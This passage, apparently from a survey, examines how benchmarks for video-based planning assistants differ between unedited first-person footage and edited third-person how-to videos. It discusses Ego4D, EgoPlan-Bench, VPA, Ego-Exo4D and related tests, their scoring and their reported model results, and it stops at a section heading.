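# First-person video benchmarks for planning assistants, and what third-person footage leaves out

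## What a planning assistant sees and what a test must show it

First-person (egocentric) video comes from a camera on the head or body of the person or robot doing a task. Third-person (exocentric) video comes from a camera that watches the actor from outside. A planning assistant is a program in smart glasses or on a robot that advises on the next step of a practical task. It has to work from first-person video, but much of the research behind it was developed with third-person video. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021), in *Ego4D*, observed that the influential internet collections show brief, isolated moments from a spectator's view, while a robot or a pair of augmented-reality glasses receives one long stream from within the action.

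Such an assistant usually runs on a multimodal model, a language model that also takes images or video as input. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the common design in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. An encoder turns the frames into numerical features, and a connector converts those into a sequence that the language model can process along with a text question. The model can process only a limited amount of input at once, so developers trade coverage of a long recording against visual detail, and heavy compression can lose brief events and small objects.

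Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many video benchmarks are multiple-choice. The model gets a video, a question and, typically, four options, one right and three wrong (the distractors), and its score is the share of questions it gets right. With four options, random guessing would score 25% on average (the chance level), so a score of 40% is only 15 percentage points better than guessing.

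A model may score well above chance without using the video. If a question asks what to do next when making tea, and the wrong options are about mowing a lawn, the model can answer from the wording alone. Researchers check for this by giving a model the same questions without any images. The gap between this score, called the blind baseline, and the full score shows how much the images contribute. Wu and colleagues list similar checks, such as supplying a single frame or shuffling the order of the frames.

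### The view from the wearer's head

Suppose a camera wearer, here someone in smart glasses, wants tea with milk. They dropped a tea bag into a cup on the counter forty seconds ago, and the kettle has just boiled. The milk is in the fridge behind them. The camera now shows the kettle and the outside of the cup, but it doesn't show the milk or the tea bag, which is below the rim.

This scene is typical of first-person footage. The picture swings whenever the wearer's head turns. Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) list other difficulties in *HD-EPIC*, a set of 41 hours of recordings from nine home kitchens: the movements that matter are slight, hands cover the objects they handle, and objects keep leaving the frame. The actions are also short, averaging 2.0 seconds in videos that average 15.9 minutes. A model that receives one frame every ten seconds has about a one in five chance of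 catching a two-second action. If it misses the bag going into the cup, it has to infer this from later traces, which the rim hides in this scene.

What the camera captures also depends on how it is mounted. Grauman and colleagues note that a head-mounted camera tilted down gives a clear view of the hands, while one facing straight ahead shares the wearer's line of sight but misses what happens close to the body. Some glasses might therefore not record the bag falling into the cup, however many frames the model gets.

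People at home also don't proceed in recipe order. For *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018) asked 32 people to record every visit to their own kitchen for three days. The participants washed a few dishes while cooking, searched for things, stopped to think and changed their minds. Damen and colleagues point out that people who follow instructions for a recording tend to carry out the steps in sequence. A model trained only on such recordings has few examples of interruptions to learn from.

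Finally, the assistant cannot see the future. When the tea-maker asks for advice, the frames that show the water going into the cup do not exist yet. A benchmark uses finished recordings, so its designers must decide where to stop the video. If they give the model the whole file, it can see in the later frames what the assistant would have had to decide.

### Footage made for viewers

A camera across the room avoids several of these problems because it can show the person, the cup and the fridge in one picture, and it stays still when the person turns around.

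Editing helps the viewer further. According to *Switch-a-View* (Majumder, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), the maker of a how-to video may start with hours of footage from several cameras, cut it down to the essential steps, and choose the viewpoint that shows each segment best. Some of those shots are close-ups of hands that look much like first-person video, but someone who already knew what was coming chose them. The presenter can also announce the step. Of the 80 instructional videos examined in *NoteIt* (2025), a paper on turning such videos into notes, 65 highlighted key information visually, with devices like text overlays, arrows and close-ups, and 78 did so in speech. Video from smart glasses has no added captions and doesn't zoom in at the key moment.

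The cuts also remove parts of the task. Online recipe videos usually keep only the crucial steps and are often sped up. To capture what such videos leave out, Perrett and colleagues marked the preparation that made each recipe step possible, such as taking a tomato out of storage, washing it, and finding a knife and board. They found such preparation for 93.1% of steps. It took 54.5 seconds on average, compared with 78.2 seconds for the step itself. A film about tea may show the milk already next to the cup, so an assistant that has learned only from films may never have seen anyone fetch it.

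Two large collections supply unedited first-person footage for tests of planning. Damen and colleagues released the first, EPIC-KITCHENS, which began with 55 hours from head-mounted cameras. A later version, EPIC-KITCHENS-100, has 100 hours in 700 videos and about 90,000 labeled action segments, according to *Technical Report* (2021), a paper on recognizing and anticipating those actions. The second collection, Ego4D, has 3,670 hours from 931 camera wearers in nine countries, and it extends well beyond kitchens to carpentry, gardening, shopping and many other activities.

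Both collections come with narrations, short time-stamped descriptions of what the wearer does. For Ego4D, annotators wrote an average of 13.2 sentences per minute of video. The narrations are convenient for test designers because they list actions in order, but the list is incomplete. In EPIC-KITCHENS, participants described their own videos and mentioned opening things more often than closing them, because their attention had moved on to the next goal. A test that takes its answers from the narrations will therefore include "close the fridge" less often than people close fridges.

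### Two questions about one cup of tea

A comprehension question is about what the video shows or showed. An example for the scene above could be "What did the person put into the cup?", with a tea bag, a sugar cube, a spoon and instant coffee as the options.

A planning question asks what someone should do next, or in what order they should do things, to reach a stated goal. For example: "The person wants a cup of tea with milk. What should they do now?" The options are to put a tea bag into the cup, pour in hot water, pour in milk, or take the bag out. The answer is to pour in hot water.

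According to *EgoPlan-Bench* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of such questions, a model answering a planning question needs the goal, the task progress (the record of what has happened so far, usually the video up to now), the current observation (the last frame before the decision) and general knowledge of the world. The two tea questions depend much more on some of these than on others.

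| Evidence | In the tea example | To say what went into the cup | To choose the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tea with milk | Not needed | Needed: the same hot water could go into a pan |
| Task progress | The bag went in; no water has | Needed, but only the moment with the bag | Needed: otherwise adding a bag looks just as sensible |
| Current observation | A boiled kettle within reach, no milk in sight | Not needed | Needed: it shows what the person can do right now |
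| World knowledge | Tea steeps in hot water, and milk can wait | Enough to recognize a tea bag | Needed: it puts water before milk |

All four options are part of making tea, so the wording doesn't strongly favor any of them. Chen and colleagues took the wrong options for their questions from other actions under the same goal. This seems to have worked. The ACE-Brain Team's *ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026) reports that two models scored within three points of chance on these questions when they got no images.

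A few minutes later the tea has steeped, the bag is out, and the sensible next action is to get the milk from the fridge. Most people would say so without having seen any milk. But Chen and colleagues told the annotators who checked their questions that a right answer must involve objects clearly visible in the last frame. With the fridge door shut, "take the milk" fails that rule, and the question is dropped unless it has another acceptable option. The rule produces answers that people can agree on, but it also excludes a type of decision that an assistant faces all the time, because a worn camera has a narrow and shifting view.

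### Listing steps, judging progress, choosing what comes next

The word "planning" covers at least three abilities, and benchmarks do not always specify which one they score. The first is listing the steps of a task, such as making tea: boil water, put the bag in, pour, wait, remove the bag, fetch the milk, add it. This requires no video, only the goal and some knowledge of tea. The second is judging which steps are done, under way, failed or not started. This execution state is specific to one kitchen at one moment, so knowledge of tea cannot supply it. The third is choosing the next step, which draws on both the list of steps and the execution state. *ACE-Brain-0.7* formalizes this division as task structure and execution state.

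There is evidence from robotics that a model can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of tabletop tasks in which a robot picks up and places objects, includes separate tests of several multimodal models on 145 scenes and 562 annotated frames. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke instructions into the right steps in 91.7% of cases, tracked the state of the scene correctly in 53.2%, and named a valid next step in 85.4%. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, scored 86.9%, 11.7% and 63.2% on the same measures.

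The two figures are hard to compare directly because state answers are marked more strictly. A state answer counts only if all of it is correct, while any valid next step is accepted. Comparing the models with each other is safer. They are about five points apart at listing steps and more than forty at tracking state, so a test of listing alone would have made them look nearly equal. Qwen3.5-9B also recognized just 44.4% of finished steps as finished, and an assistant with that fault would keep telling the tea-maker to put in a bag after they had done so. The test used robot scenes rather than head-camera video, so the numbers do not carry over directly, but a planning assistant needs the same abilities.

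### Predicting the person or serving the goal

Action anticipation, a related task that is easy to confuse with planning, requires a model to predict what the camera wearer *will* do. In the version that Damen and colleagues set up, a model watches a short stretch of video that ends one second before an action begins, and must name the action's verb and noun. Grauman and colleagues included a longer-range version in Ego4D, in which the model predicts the wearer's coming sequence of actions. Neither version gives the model a goal, and the right answer is whatever the wearer went on to do.

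Anticipating what a person will do next and planning what they should do next often give the same answer, since people mostly do what serves their goals. But suppose someone making tea has boiled the kettle and put the bag in the cup, then reaches for a cloth to wipe the counter. The right anticipation is "take cloth", but the right plan is still to pour the water. If they are instead about to pour cold milk onto the dry bag, correct anticipation only requires predicting the mistake, while a useful assistant would warn them before they make it.

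A model can also anticipate actions from cues that have little to do with the task. Perrett and colleagues tracked wearers' gaze and found that, where such a glance could be measured, wearers looked at an object's location before picking it up 94.8% of the time, four seconds ahead on average. A model that detects where the wearer is looking could do well without identifying what the person is making. Habit is another such cue. The neural networks that Damen and colleagues tried in 2018 predicted "put" too often, because people who pick something up tend to put it down again. The networks also did worse when given more than one second of video. Damen and colleagues concluded that better methods would need a long-term understanding of the goal.

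Planning benchmarks made from recordings still have part of this problem. In *EgoPlan-Bench*, the answer marked correct is initially the action the wearer took next. Annotators then choose the best option for the stated goal, and they keep a question only if they agree with each other and with the recording. This should remove the detour with the cloth, but a better action that the wearer never thought of still can't be the correct answer. The terminology can also be confusing, because *ACE-Brain-0.7* uses "anticipation" for choosing the next step toward a goal, which this report calls planning.

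A benchmark for planning assistants has to meet two conditions. Its input should match what an assistant gets, which is unedited first-person video that stops at the present moment. Its questions should also require planning, so that a model can't answer them from the wording, by recognizing what is on the screen, or by guessing at habits. A benchmark can meet one condition without the other. For example, asking what went into the cup in head-camera footage uses the right input but tests only comprehension. Asking for the next step in a polished film about making tea does require a plan, but the input is wrong because the film has been arranged to show the milk already beside the cup.

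## Visual Planning for Assistance: testing plans on edited instructional video

Visual Planning for Assistance (VPA) is a benchmark that tests planning on how-to videos from YouTube. Patel, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Pretrained Language Models as Visual Planners for Human Assistance* as a test for assistants that guide people through tasks like building a shelf. Researchers were still reporting scores on it in 2026.

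### From a picture of the goal to a goal in words

VPA grew out of an earlier task called procedure planning. In *Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2019) showed a model the starting situation and the finished result from a how-to video and asked for the actions in between. The model did not see how the person had reached the starting point.

Patel and colleagues objected that someone who needs help can't supply a picture of the finished result. In VPA, the goal is instead a short phrase, such as "build a shelf". The model gets this phrase and the video up to the present moment, and must name the next one, three or four steps in order, choosing from a fixed list of actions. Patel and colleagues call the video "untrimmed", meaning they did not cut it into steps, but the uploader may still have edited it heavily.

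One video supplies several questions, each stopping at a later step. Patel and colleagues require at least four steps to remain, so a seven-step video yields three questions, none of which starts close to the end of the task.

### Where the videos and labels come from

The footage comes from two existing collections. *COIN* (2019) presented the larger one, which has 11,827 YouTube videos totaling 476 hours. Its makers chose 12 domains, such as vehicles, dishes and housework, after looking at how instruction websites organize their material. They then picked 180 tasks whose videos people often watch. Six experts browsed the videos and defined 778 steps. For each video, one paid worker marked where the steps start and end, a second adjusted the marks, and a third checked them as the video played. The average video lasts 2.36 minutes and has 3.91 labeled steps of about 15 seconds each.

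Zhukov, Alayrac and colleagues described the other collection, CrossTask, in *Cross-task weakly supervised learning from instructional videos* (2019). To build it, they started with written instructions on wikiHow and looked for tasks that involve handling objects, appear often on YouTube and have a fixed order of steps. VPA uses the 18 tasks that they labeled in full, which range from jacking up a car (3 steps) to changing a tire (11). Tasks average 7.4 steps, and videos average just under five minutes.

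### Segmenting the video, then forecasting

Patel and colleagues also built a two-stage model for the task, called VLaMP. In the segmentation stage, a video classifier assigns an action to every second of the recording, and VLaMP merges runs of the same action into one step. Twelve seconds of "pour water" followed by three of "remove bag" become a history of two steps. VLaMP also keeps a few frames from around the start of each step.

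In the forecasting stage, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues that history. A connector network converts the frames into a form that GPT-2 can process alongside the step names. GPT-2 then predicts the next action and the visual features that the camera would record at that point, which it uses to predict the action after that. The program keeps several candidate plans as it predicts, so it can choose one with a slightly less likely first step if the rest of the plan fits better.

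Segmentation is a comprehension problem, since it establishes what has happened, while forecasting is closer to planning. VLaMP handles the two separately, so Patel and colleagues could measure how much errors in each one reduce performance.

### Scoring a plan against one recording

Patel and colleagues compare each predicted plan with what the person in the video did next. Suppose someone making tea in a video pours the water, takes out the bag and adds milk. The table shows scores for two wrong predictions, one with the last two steps swapped and one with sugar in place of milk.

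| Measure | Definition | Steps swapped | Sugar for milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if every step matches in order, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean accuracy | Share of positions that hold the right step | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Mean intersection over union | Steps in both plans, divided by steps in either, ignoring order | 1 | 1/2 |

The benchmark averages these values over all test questions. Success rate is the strictest measure, and it counts only the recorded order as correct. Many people add milk to tea before taking out the bag, but a model that suggests this order scores zero if the video shows the reverse. *Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos via Contextual Modeling and Model-based Policy Learning* (2021) had already raised this problem for procedure planning, noting that a cook can usually add salt and sugar in either order.

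Patel and colleagues compared VLaMP with an adapted version of Chang and colleagues' model and with simple rules. One rule picks a random action from those that belong to the goal. Another picks the action that most often followed the previous step in the training videos for that goal. The figures are percentages.

| Method | CrossTask: next step right | CrossTask: success, 3 steps | CrossTask: success, 4 steps | COIN: next step right | COIN: success, 3 steps | COIN: success, 4 steps |
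|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, given the goal | 13.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Most frequent, given the goal | 12.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 23.9 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' model, adapted | 33.4 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 29.3 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| VLaMP | 50.6 | 10.3 | 4.4 | 45.2 | 18.3 | 9.0 |

VLaMP is clearly better at predicting the next step. But for four-step plans on COIN, counting which step usually follows which achieves the same success rate. VLaMP still predicts about twice as many individual steps in the right position there (35.2% against 16.3%), so it has learned something that the counts don't capture. The tie suggests that many of the COIN sequences a method can match exactly are the common ones.

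### How much the video contributes

Patel and colleagues separated the two stages by replacing the classifier's output on CrossTask with the correct history. Success on three-step plans rose from 10.3% to 15.2%. The classifier was right 80.2% of the time, but its errors still reduced the achievable score by about a third.

Patel and colleagues then removed all the frames and left only the correct list of past steps. Success fell only from 15.2% to 14.9%, but accuracy on the next step fell from 64.8% to 48.0%. So when the model has an accurate list of past steps, the frames help a lot with predicting the next step but add almost nothing to its success on whole plans. Knowledge from text matters more to getting the whole plan right. When the researchers trained the same network without GPT-2's language training, success dropped to 10.7%.

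The frames may help with the next step simply because they show it beginning, so the model only has to recognize it. According to *PDPP* (2023), a paper on another planning model, the current observation in VPA runs from two seconds before the first action to be predicted until two seconds after it begins. Patel and colleagues instead describe the frames as centered on steps already in the history, which does not quite match that account.

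### What filming and editing change

Waiting time is the easiest omission to check. Strawberry cake videos in CrossTask average 5 minutes 36 seconds, less than a cake needs in the oven, which strongly suggests that the makers cut or skipped the baking. The task's nine labeled steps omit it too, going from putting the dough into the form to spreading the cream. A model could therefore match the labels by recommending cream on raw dough, but a person who followed that advice would ruin the cake.

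Zhukov and colleagues found that, on average, 31% of a task's listed steps are missing from a given video, rising to 48% for pickling cucumbers. They attribute this to omissions and to differences in how people do the task. The videos probably also leave out people searching for things. Perrett and colleagues reported that online recipe videos usually keep only the crucial steps, but nobody has measured this for COIN or CrossTask.

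Missing steps also lower the success rate. If a planner reproduces the wikiHow list perfectly, but each step is independently absent from a video 31% of the time, the next four steps on the list will all appear in only 0.69⁴, or about 23%, of cases. A trained model can exceed this rough estimate by learning which steps people tend to leave out, but it is then partly predicting how the video was edited.

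Even after editing, instructional videos contain a lot of footage outside the labeled steps. In CrossTask, 72% of the footage shows no labeled step, often because someone is talking. In COIN, labeled steps take up about 58 of the 142 seconds in an average video. A model tested on VPA therefore has to ignore irrelevant footage, as an assistant would, but the kind of footage differs, since someone wearing smart glasses is more likely to be walking around the kitchen than explaining a recipe to viewers.

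Majumder and colleagues described how makers of how-to videos choose the viewpoint that shows each segment best. For COIN and CrossTask this is an inference, because their labels cover tasks and steps but not camera positions. If it holds, the frames before a step will often show the object the step needs, which reveals part of the answer.

The claim that errors are rare is also an inference. People who publish a demonstration have good reason to reshoot a failed attempt, and neither collection has a label for steps that went wrong. Even if a mistake stayed in the video, there would be no question about how to recover from it.

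The steps only partly follow a script. The labels do, because Zhukov and colleagues selected tasks for their fixed order and COIN's experts reduced each task to its core steps, but the filming is looser. Zhukov and colleagues describe most of their videos as unprofessional, with narrators who wander off the subject. They also measured how closely the videos keep to the listed order, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.86, with 1.00 for jacking up a car and 0.66 for taco salad.

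### The charge against VPA and against general video benchmarks

In the paper on EgoPlan-Bench, a benchmark built from first-person video, Chen and colleagues complained that VPA's videos often show a third-person view, that they have scripts and edits designed in advance, and that researchers had hardly tried multimodal models on them. They did not count how many videos are third-person or how many are scripted or edited. The complaint about viewpoint is plausible, and it matters because Patel and colleagues described their model as handling "egocentric observations" but tested it on YouTube demonstrations. The complaint about edits is well supported, but the one about scripts goes too far for CrossTask, given what Zhukov and colleagues report about their narrators. The complaint about models is out of date, as later work has tested several large language models and multimodal models on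 VPA.

A year later, *EgoPlan-Bench2* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the criticism to general video benchmarks, saying that the videos in Video-MME, MVBench, MLVU and others are not first-person and that the questions mainly test comprehension. Video-MME is useful for checking these claims because its makers described in detail how they built it.

For *Video-MME*, Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024) collected 900 YouTube videos, totaling 254 hours, from areas such as film, sports competitions and everyday life. Annotators watched each video in full and wrote three questions about it, each with four options. The 12 question types cover perception, reasoning and summarizing, and include questions such as why a character was injured. The model receives frames from the whole video before it answers. Qiu and colleagues are right about this half of their criticism, because the questions are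 about the video's content and a model that has seen the end of a video has no next step to choose.

The claim about viewpoint is harder to confirm. Fu and colleagues sorted the videos by subject and length, not camera position, and a collection that includes esports and records of daily life could well contain some first-person shots. A safer claim is that Video-MME wasn't designed around first-person video and has no separate score for it.

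Instructional videos also usually have spoken commentary, which is missing from footage of someone making tea at home. Subtitles raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in the 2024 tests, from 75.0% to 81.3% overall, and from 67.4% to 77.4% on videos of half an hour to an hour.

Video-MME does test some things that matter for an assistant, including the memory a model needs to keep track of a task. Fu and colleagues estimated how much footage a person must see to confirm an answer, and the median for the long videos was about 15 minutes. They also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the questions without the video, and it got fewer than 15% right. That is below the 25% chance level, presumably because annotators had to revise the questions it could answer from the text alone.

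### Why researchers still use how-to videos

The main advantage of how-to videos is that their goals are known. Someone who searches YouTube for "change a tire" gets videos of people changing tires. Much of the activity in Ego4D has no clear purpose, and Qiu and colleagues had to use GPT-4 to work out goals from the narrations. How-to collections also contain many recordings of the same task, at least 80 for each main task in CrossTask, so researchers can see how the steps vary from person to person. That is difficult with recordings of daily life, where a task may appear only once or twice.

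The fixed lists of steps make scoring simple because a program can check whether two labels match. Patel and colleagues chose COIN and CrossTask partly for this reason and left free-form plans to later work. COIN also offers more variety than EPIC-KITCHENS, which was recorded only in kitchens, since it includes car repair, gardening and nursing. The size of COIN and CrossTask is less of an advantage than it used to be, because Ego4D now has several times as many hours as the two combined.

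Scores on VPA have kept rising. Patel and colleagues had found that simply prompting GPT-3, a much larger language model than GPT-2, never produced a fully correct four-step plan on COIN. *Propose, Assess, Search* (2024) introduced VidAssist, which searches for a plan by having a language model suggest next steps and then assess them. With only three worked examples, VidAssist beat VLaMP's success rate on four-step plans by 4.8 percentage points on COIN and 3.0 on CrossTask. *Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction* (2025) reported a gain of 5.7 points over VidAssist on COIN, using a language model about a tenth the size. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) reported the best results on 8 of 12 VPA measures, though its comparison did not include that smaller model.

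Absolute success rates remain low. In a comparison in *RECIPE* (Seminara, Furnari and Torresani, 2026), the best rate for four-step plans on CrossTask was 9.9%. That figure is a poor measure of how often the plans would have worked, because the videos omit so many steps and only one order counts as correct.

Seminara and colleagues also let models write plans in their own words and had a language model grade them on six criteria, including whether each step has what it needs from earlier ones. They still used CrossTask and COIN, but added first-person collections such as EgoPER, which shows people making mistakes. The grader accepts different wording, but it compares each plan with a single recorded one and isn't given the video, so it can't check whether an ingredient such as milk is within reach.

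Seminara and colleagues also found that training a model on one recorded order made its plans less varied and lowered their grades. They had the model write ten plans for each of 100 COIN situations and scored how much the plans differed in substance, from 0 to 1. After training on the recorded continuations, the score fell from 0.348 to 0.165. They also trained the original model by rewarding plans that resembled the narration of any of a large number of how-to videos. That version kept its diversity, at 0.373, and got higher grades than the original model.

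## Ego-Exo4D and its successors: the same activity filmed from two viewpoints

The how-to videos in VPA differ from smart-glasses footage in viewpoint, editing and commentary, so if a model did worse on one kind of video, researchers couldn't tell which difference was responsible. Paired recordings isolate the viewpoint. One camera on the wearer's head and another across the room film the same activity, and researchers give a model the same questions with each video.

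### Two cameras on one activity

Charades-Ego (2018) is an early collection of paired first-person and third-person videos of everyday activities at home. Researchers still use it to test whether models recognize actions. Many newer tests draw on Ego-Exo4D (2024), a collection of videos of skilled activities such as cooking, bike repair and soccer, made by many of the researchers behind Ego4D. According to *Exo2Ego* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), Ego-Exo4D has 5,035 groups of recordings, each 1 to 42 minutes long. A group consists of one first-person video and four or five third-person videos recorded at the same time. Most groups also have time-stamped narrations from two annotators.

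Ego-Exo4D films each activity from both viewpoints at the same time, so clips from each camera can cover the same seconds of the same performance. In EgoExoLearn, another paired collection, the third-person videos are demonstrations and the first-person videos show people carrying out the task separately, so two paired videos can differ in much more than the camera.

### What a model misses from across the room

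Ego-in-Exo Perception, a benchmark that Reilly, Govind and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From My View to Yours*, is the most useful source for directly measuring what is lost with a change of viewpoint. They were interested in monitoring people's daily activities at home, where a fixed camera is practical but a worn one is not, so they wanted to know how much of the detail in first-person video a model can recover from third-person video.

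GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote multiple-choice questions about cooking clips from Ego-Exo4D, using descriptions of the camera wearer's actions and a list of objects visible in the first-person video. Four annotators then removed questions that were wrong, too easy or impossible to answer from the outside camera, which left 3,881 of 5,689. The table gives the scores of one open model, VideoLLaMA3, on both views, in percent.

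| Question type | What it asks | First-person | Third-person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action understanding | What the person is doing, such as cutting or peeling a pepper | 81.8 | 66.5 | 15.3 |
| Task-relevant region | What else is near the work, such as a toaster on the counter | 83.9 | 79.6 | 4.3 |
| Human-object interaction | What the person does with an object, or which object they use | 78.9 | 74.5 | 4.4 |
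| Hand identification | Which hand performs the action | 67.1 | 64.1 | 3.0 |
| Average | | 77.9 | 71.2 | 6.7 |

The model's score drops most on naming the action, probably because cutting and peeling look much alike when the hands take up a small part of the picture. Writing the questions from the first-person view widens the average gap, while dropping questions that the outside camera can't answer narrows it. The 6.7-point average gap is therefore roughly how much the model loses on details that people can make out from either view.

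Some of that loss comes from the model rather than the footage. Reilly and colleagues trained a copy of VideoLLaMA3 to watch only third-person video and reproduce the original's answers about the matching first-person video. They also added components that help it pick out the relevant parts of the frame. The copy scored 74.2% on third-person video, recovering a little under half of the loss. Ordinary training on third-person videos from Ego-Exo4D made the model worse, lowering its score to 65.7%.

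The tests with reduced input are less reassuring. GPT-4.1-Mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 55.7% with only the text of the questions, 69.3% with one frame from the middle of the video, and 72.4% with the full video. (These figures come from the results table and match its averages by question type. The paper's prose gives 69.8% and 73.4% for the last two.) The text-only score is about 30 points above chance for four options, so many questions have an answer that is easy to guess, although Reilly and colleagues see limited bias in it. One frame adds about 14 points and the rest of the video only three, so the benchmark mostly tests what a model can recognize in a single picture. On hand identification, the full video raised the score only from 54.4% to 59.5%.

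### What the wearer's camera misses

Third-person footage can also show what the worn camera misses, such as the layout of a room or the wearer's posture. In *Towards Comprehensive Scene Understanding*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cook asking an assistant for help. They suggest that a first-person image is enough to answer "What should I do next?" but not "Where is the cutting board?" or "How many carrots are left?". These questions are harder to separate than the example implies. If the next step is to chop the carrots, good advice depends on where the board is.

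Lee and colleagues' benchmark, E3VQA, has 4,000 questions about pairs of still images from Ego-Exo4D, with 1,000 each on pose and action, objects, counting, and spatial relations. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash received both images for every question. It scored 64.8% on questions that need only the first-person image, 54.2% on those that need only the third-person image, and 37.5% on those that need both. Lee and colleagues then had the model write several descriptions of the objects in the two images and how those objects relate, and revise each description using the others. This raised the score on questions that need both images to 53.0%, so the images contained more information than the model had been using.

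They also report that adding a second image lowers accuracy considerably when the first already contains the answer. The drop could well be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because their selection method favored questions on which a second image misleads a model. They had GPT-4o answer each candidate question from one image and then from both, and discarded the question if the answer stayed the same.

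*EgoExoMem* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models remember what happened earlier, which still images can't test. It has about 2,600 questions on synchronized videos from Ego-Exo4D and LEMMA, a collection of household tasks. Models were given the first-person video, the third-person video or both, and frames were repeated when there was only one view to keep the number of input frames constant. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on five of the eight question types, in percent.

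| What the question is about | First-person | Third-person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where someone was at a given moment | 62.5 | 72.2 | 70.9 |
| Where an object is usually kept | 58.1 | 51.4 | 62.9 |
| The state of an object, such as whole or sliced | 56.4 | 48.8 | 53.7 |
| Where one object lies relative to another | 54.4 | 44.6 | 56.3 |
| The order of steps | 34.7 | 38.9 | 44.9 |
| Average of all eight types | 52.2 | 49.5 | 55.3 |

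The averages are close, but scores on some kinds of question differ by up to ten points in either direction. An outside camera is better for locating people, and a worn one is better for judging whether a tomato is already sliced. The worn camera also does better on the relative position of objects, which is harder to explain because Liu and colleagues wrote those questions from third-person frames. Perhaps the objects are easier to recognize up close. The advantage of having both views for the order of steps is also uncertain, because the three open models they tested showed little or none.

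### Linking one view to the other

An assistant that has learned from demonstrations has to relate what someone did in front of a fixed camera to what the wearer has in front of them now. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoExoBench*, tested this with 7,330 four-option questions, drawn from six paired collections. The questions form eleven sub-tasks in three groups:

- Matching: finding the same task, action, object or person in the other view.
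- Spatial translation: picking out the camera wearer in a third-person image, matching the direction of a movement, or matching the action of a body part.
- Reasoning about time: predicting the next action, ordering two clips, comparing two sequences of steps, or judging skill against an expert's performance.

People given three minutes per question got 90.1% right on a sample of 330 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best of the 13 models, with 48.0% on the full set. Part of the gap reflects how much work the questions take, since people given only one minute scored 64.6%.

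Models fell furthest behind people at matching directions of movement between viewpoints. Given a first-person clip, they had to choose the third-person clip in which the camera wearer or an object moves in the corresponding direction. People managed this 96.7% of the time and o4-mini 30.0%, barely better than guessing. At finding the wearer in a group, o4-mini scored 73.8% and GPT-4o 41.6%, while people made no mistakes. In one example, GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step and correctly worked out that the wearer was standing next to someone in a blue jacket, but then chose the person in the blue jacket. This kind of prompting lowered accuracy on most sub-tasks. Another benchmark, EgoGapBench, directly tests whether models confuse the wearer's role with someone else's.

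He and colleagues conclude that models which do well with a single view struggle to connect two. The low scores support the claim that they struggle. But most of the sub-tasks have no single-view version, so the benchmark can't separate the difficulty of connecting the views from the difficulty of the videos themselves.

One sub-task, action prediction, comes close to a planning question. The model gets the beginning of a first-person activity and a longer third-person demonstration, and must choose the wearer's next action. In the questions based on LEMMA, the wrong options come from nearby actions in the same recording, so they all fit the task. People scored 91.1% with three minutes. The best model, the open InternVL3-78B, scored 51.0%.

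When He and colleagues ran this sub-task without the demonstration, InternVL3-78B fell to 41.9%, and another open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, fell from 39.9% to 31.7%. GPT-4o was close to chance with or without it. A third-person view can therefore help some models predict the next step. However, the longer demonstration may show that step, in which case a model only has to find the matching moment and report what follows. The right answer is also whatever the wearer did next, so the sub-task is closer to anticipation than to planning.

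Newer models are much better at one difficult task that links the two viewpoints. *EgoExo-Next* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a series of first-person frames and four third-person images of the same action. The model must choose the image that shows the next moment; the others show earlier or later ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 32.9% right indoors and 30.9% outdoors. GPT-6 reached 62.2% and 58.1%, against about 97% for people. EgoExoBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their failures may be a poor guide to how current models perform.

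### Training on one view for use in the other

Third-person video is far more plentiful than first-person video, so developers would like to train on it and use the result in smart glasses. Exo2Ego, the model that Zhang and colleagues built, is an attempt to do this. It has one encoder for third-person video and another for first-person video, and training proceeds in stages:

1. The third-person encoder learns from 103 million image and video examples from the web, and the first-person encoder from 3.8 million clips.
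2. The third-person encoder continues on 1.1 million clips from Ego-Exo4D.
3. The first-person encoder trains on the matching first-person clips. A mapping network learns to convert its output into an estimate of what the third-person encoder would have produced for the same moment.
4. The whole system trains on about 586,000 examples of first-person tasks, such as answering questions and naming actions.

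In use, Exo2Ego needs only first-person video. The language model receives the features of that video together with the estimated third-person features.

Zhang and colleagues tested Exo2Ego on eight first-person benchmarks, including the planning questions of EgoPlan-Bench, where it scored 42.7%. GPT-4o scored 36.8%, and VideoLLaMA2, which has the same type of encoder and language model as Exo2Ego, scored 29.3%. Five open models, including VideoLLaMA2, scored between 26.1% and 32.5%, just above chance. Little of what these models had learned from general video carried over to choosing the next action.

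Not all of the improvement comes from third-person knowledge, because the training also included millions of first-person clips. Exo2Ego already scored 35.1% on EgoPlan-Bench after the first two stages, before it had learned any mapping between views. The mapping stage raised this to 39.5% and the final stage to 42.7%. Even the 4.4 points from the mapping stage do not come entirely from transfer, since the first-person encoder also received new first-person clips with descriptions.

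A better test keeps the same data but removes the part of the training that pulls the estimated features toward the real third-person ones. Removing it lowered the average over the eight benchmarks from 55.6% to 51.4%. By comparison, simply training VideoLLaMA2 on the first-person clips from the first stage raised its average from 38.9% to 45.2%. Guidance from third-person video is therefore useful, but it does not replace first-person data. Zhang and colleagues did not report the effect of removing the guidance on EgoPlan-Bench alone, so the guidance's value for planning is unknown.

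### From a loss in recognition to a claim about planning

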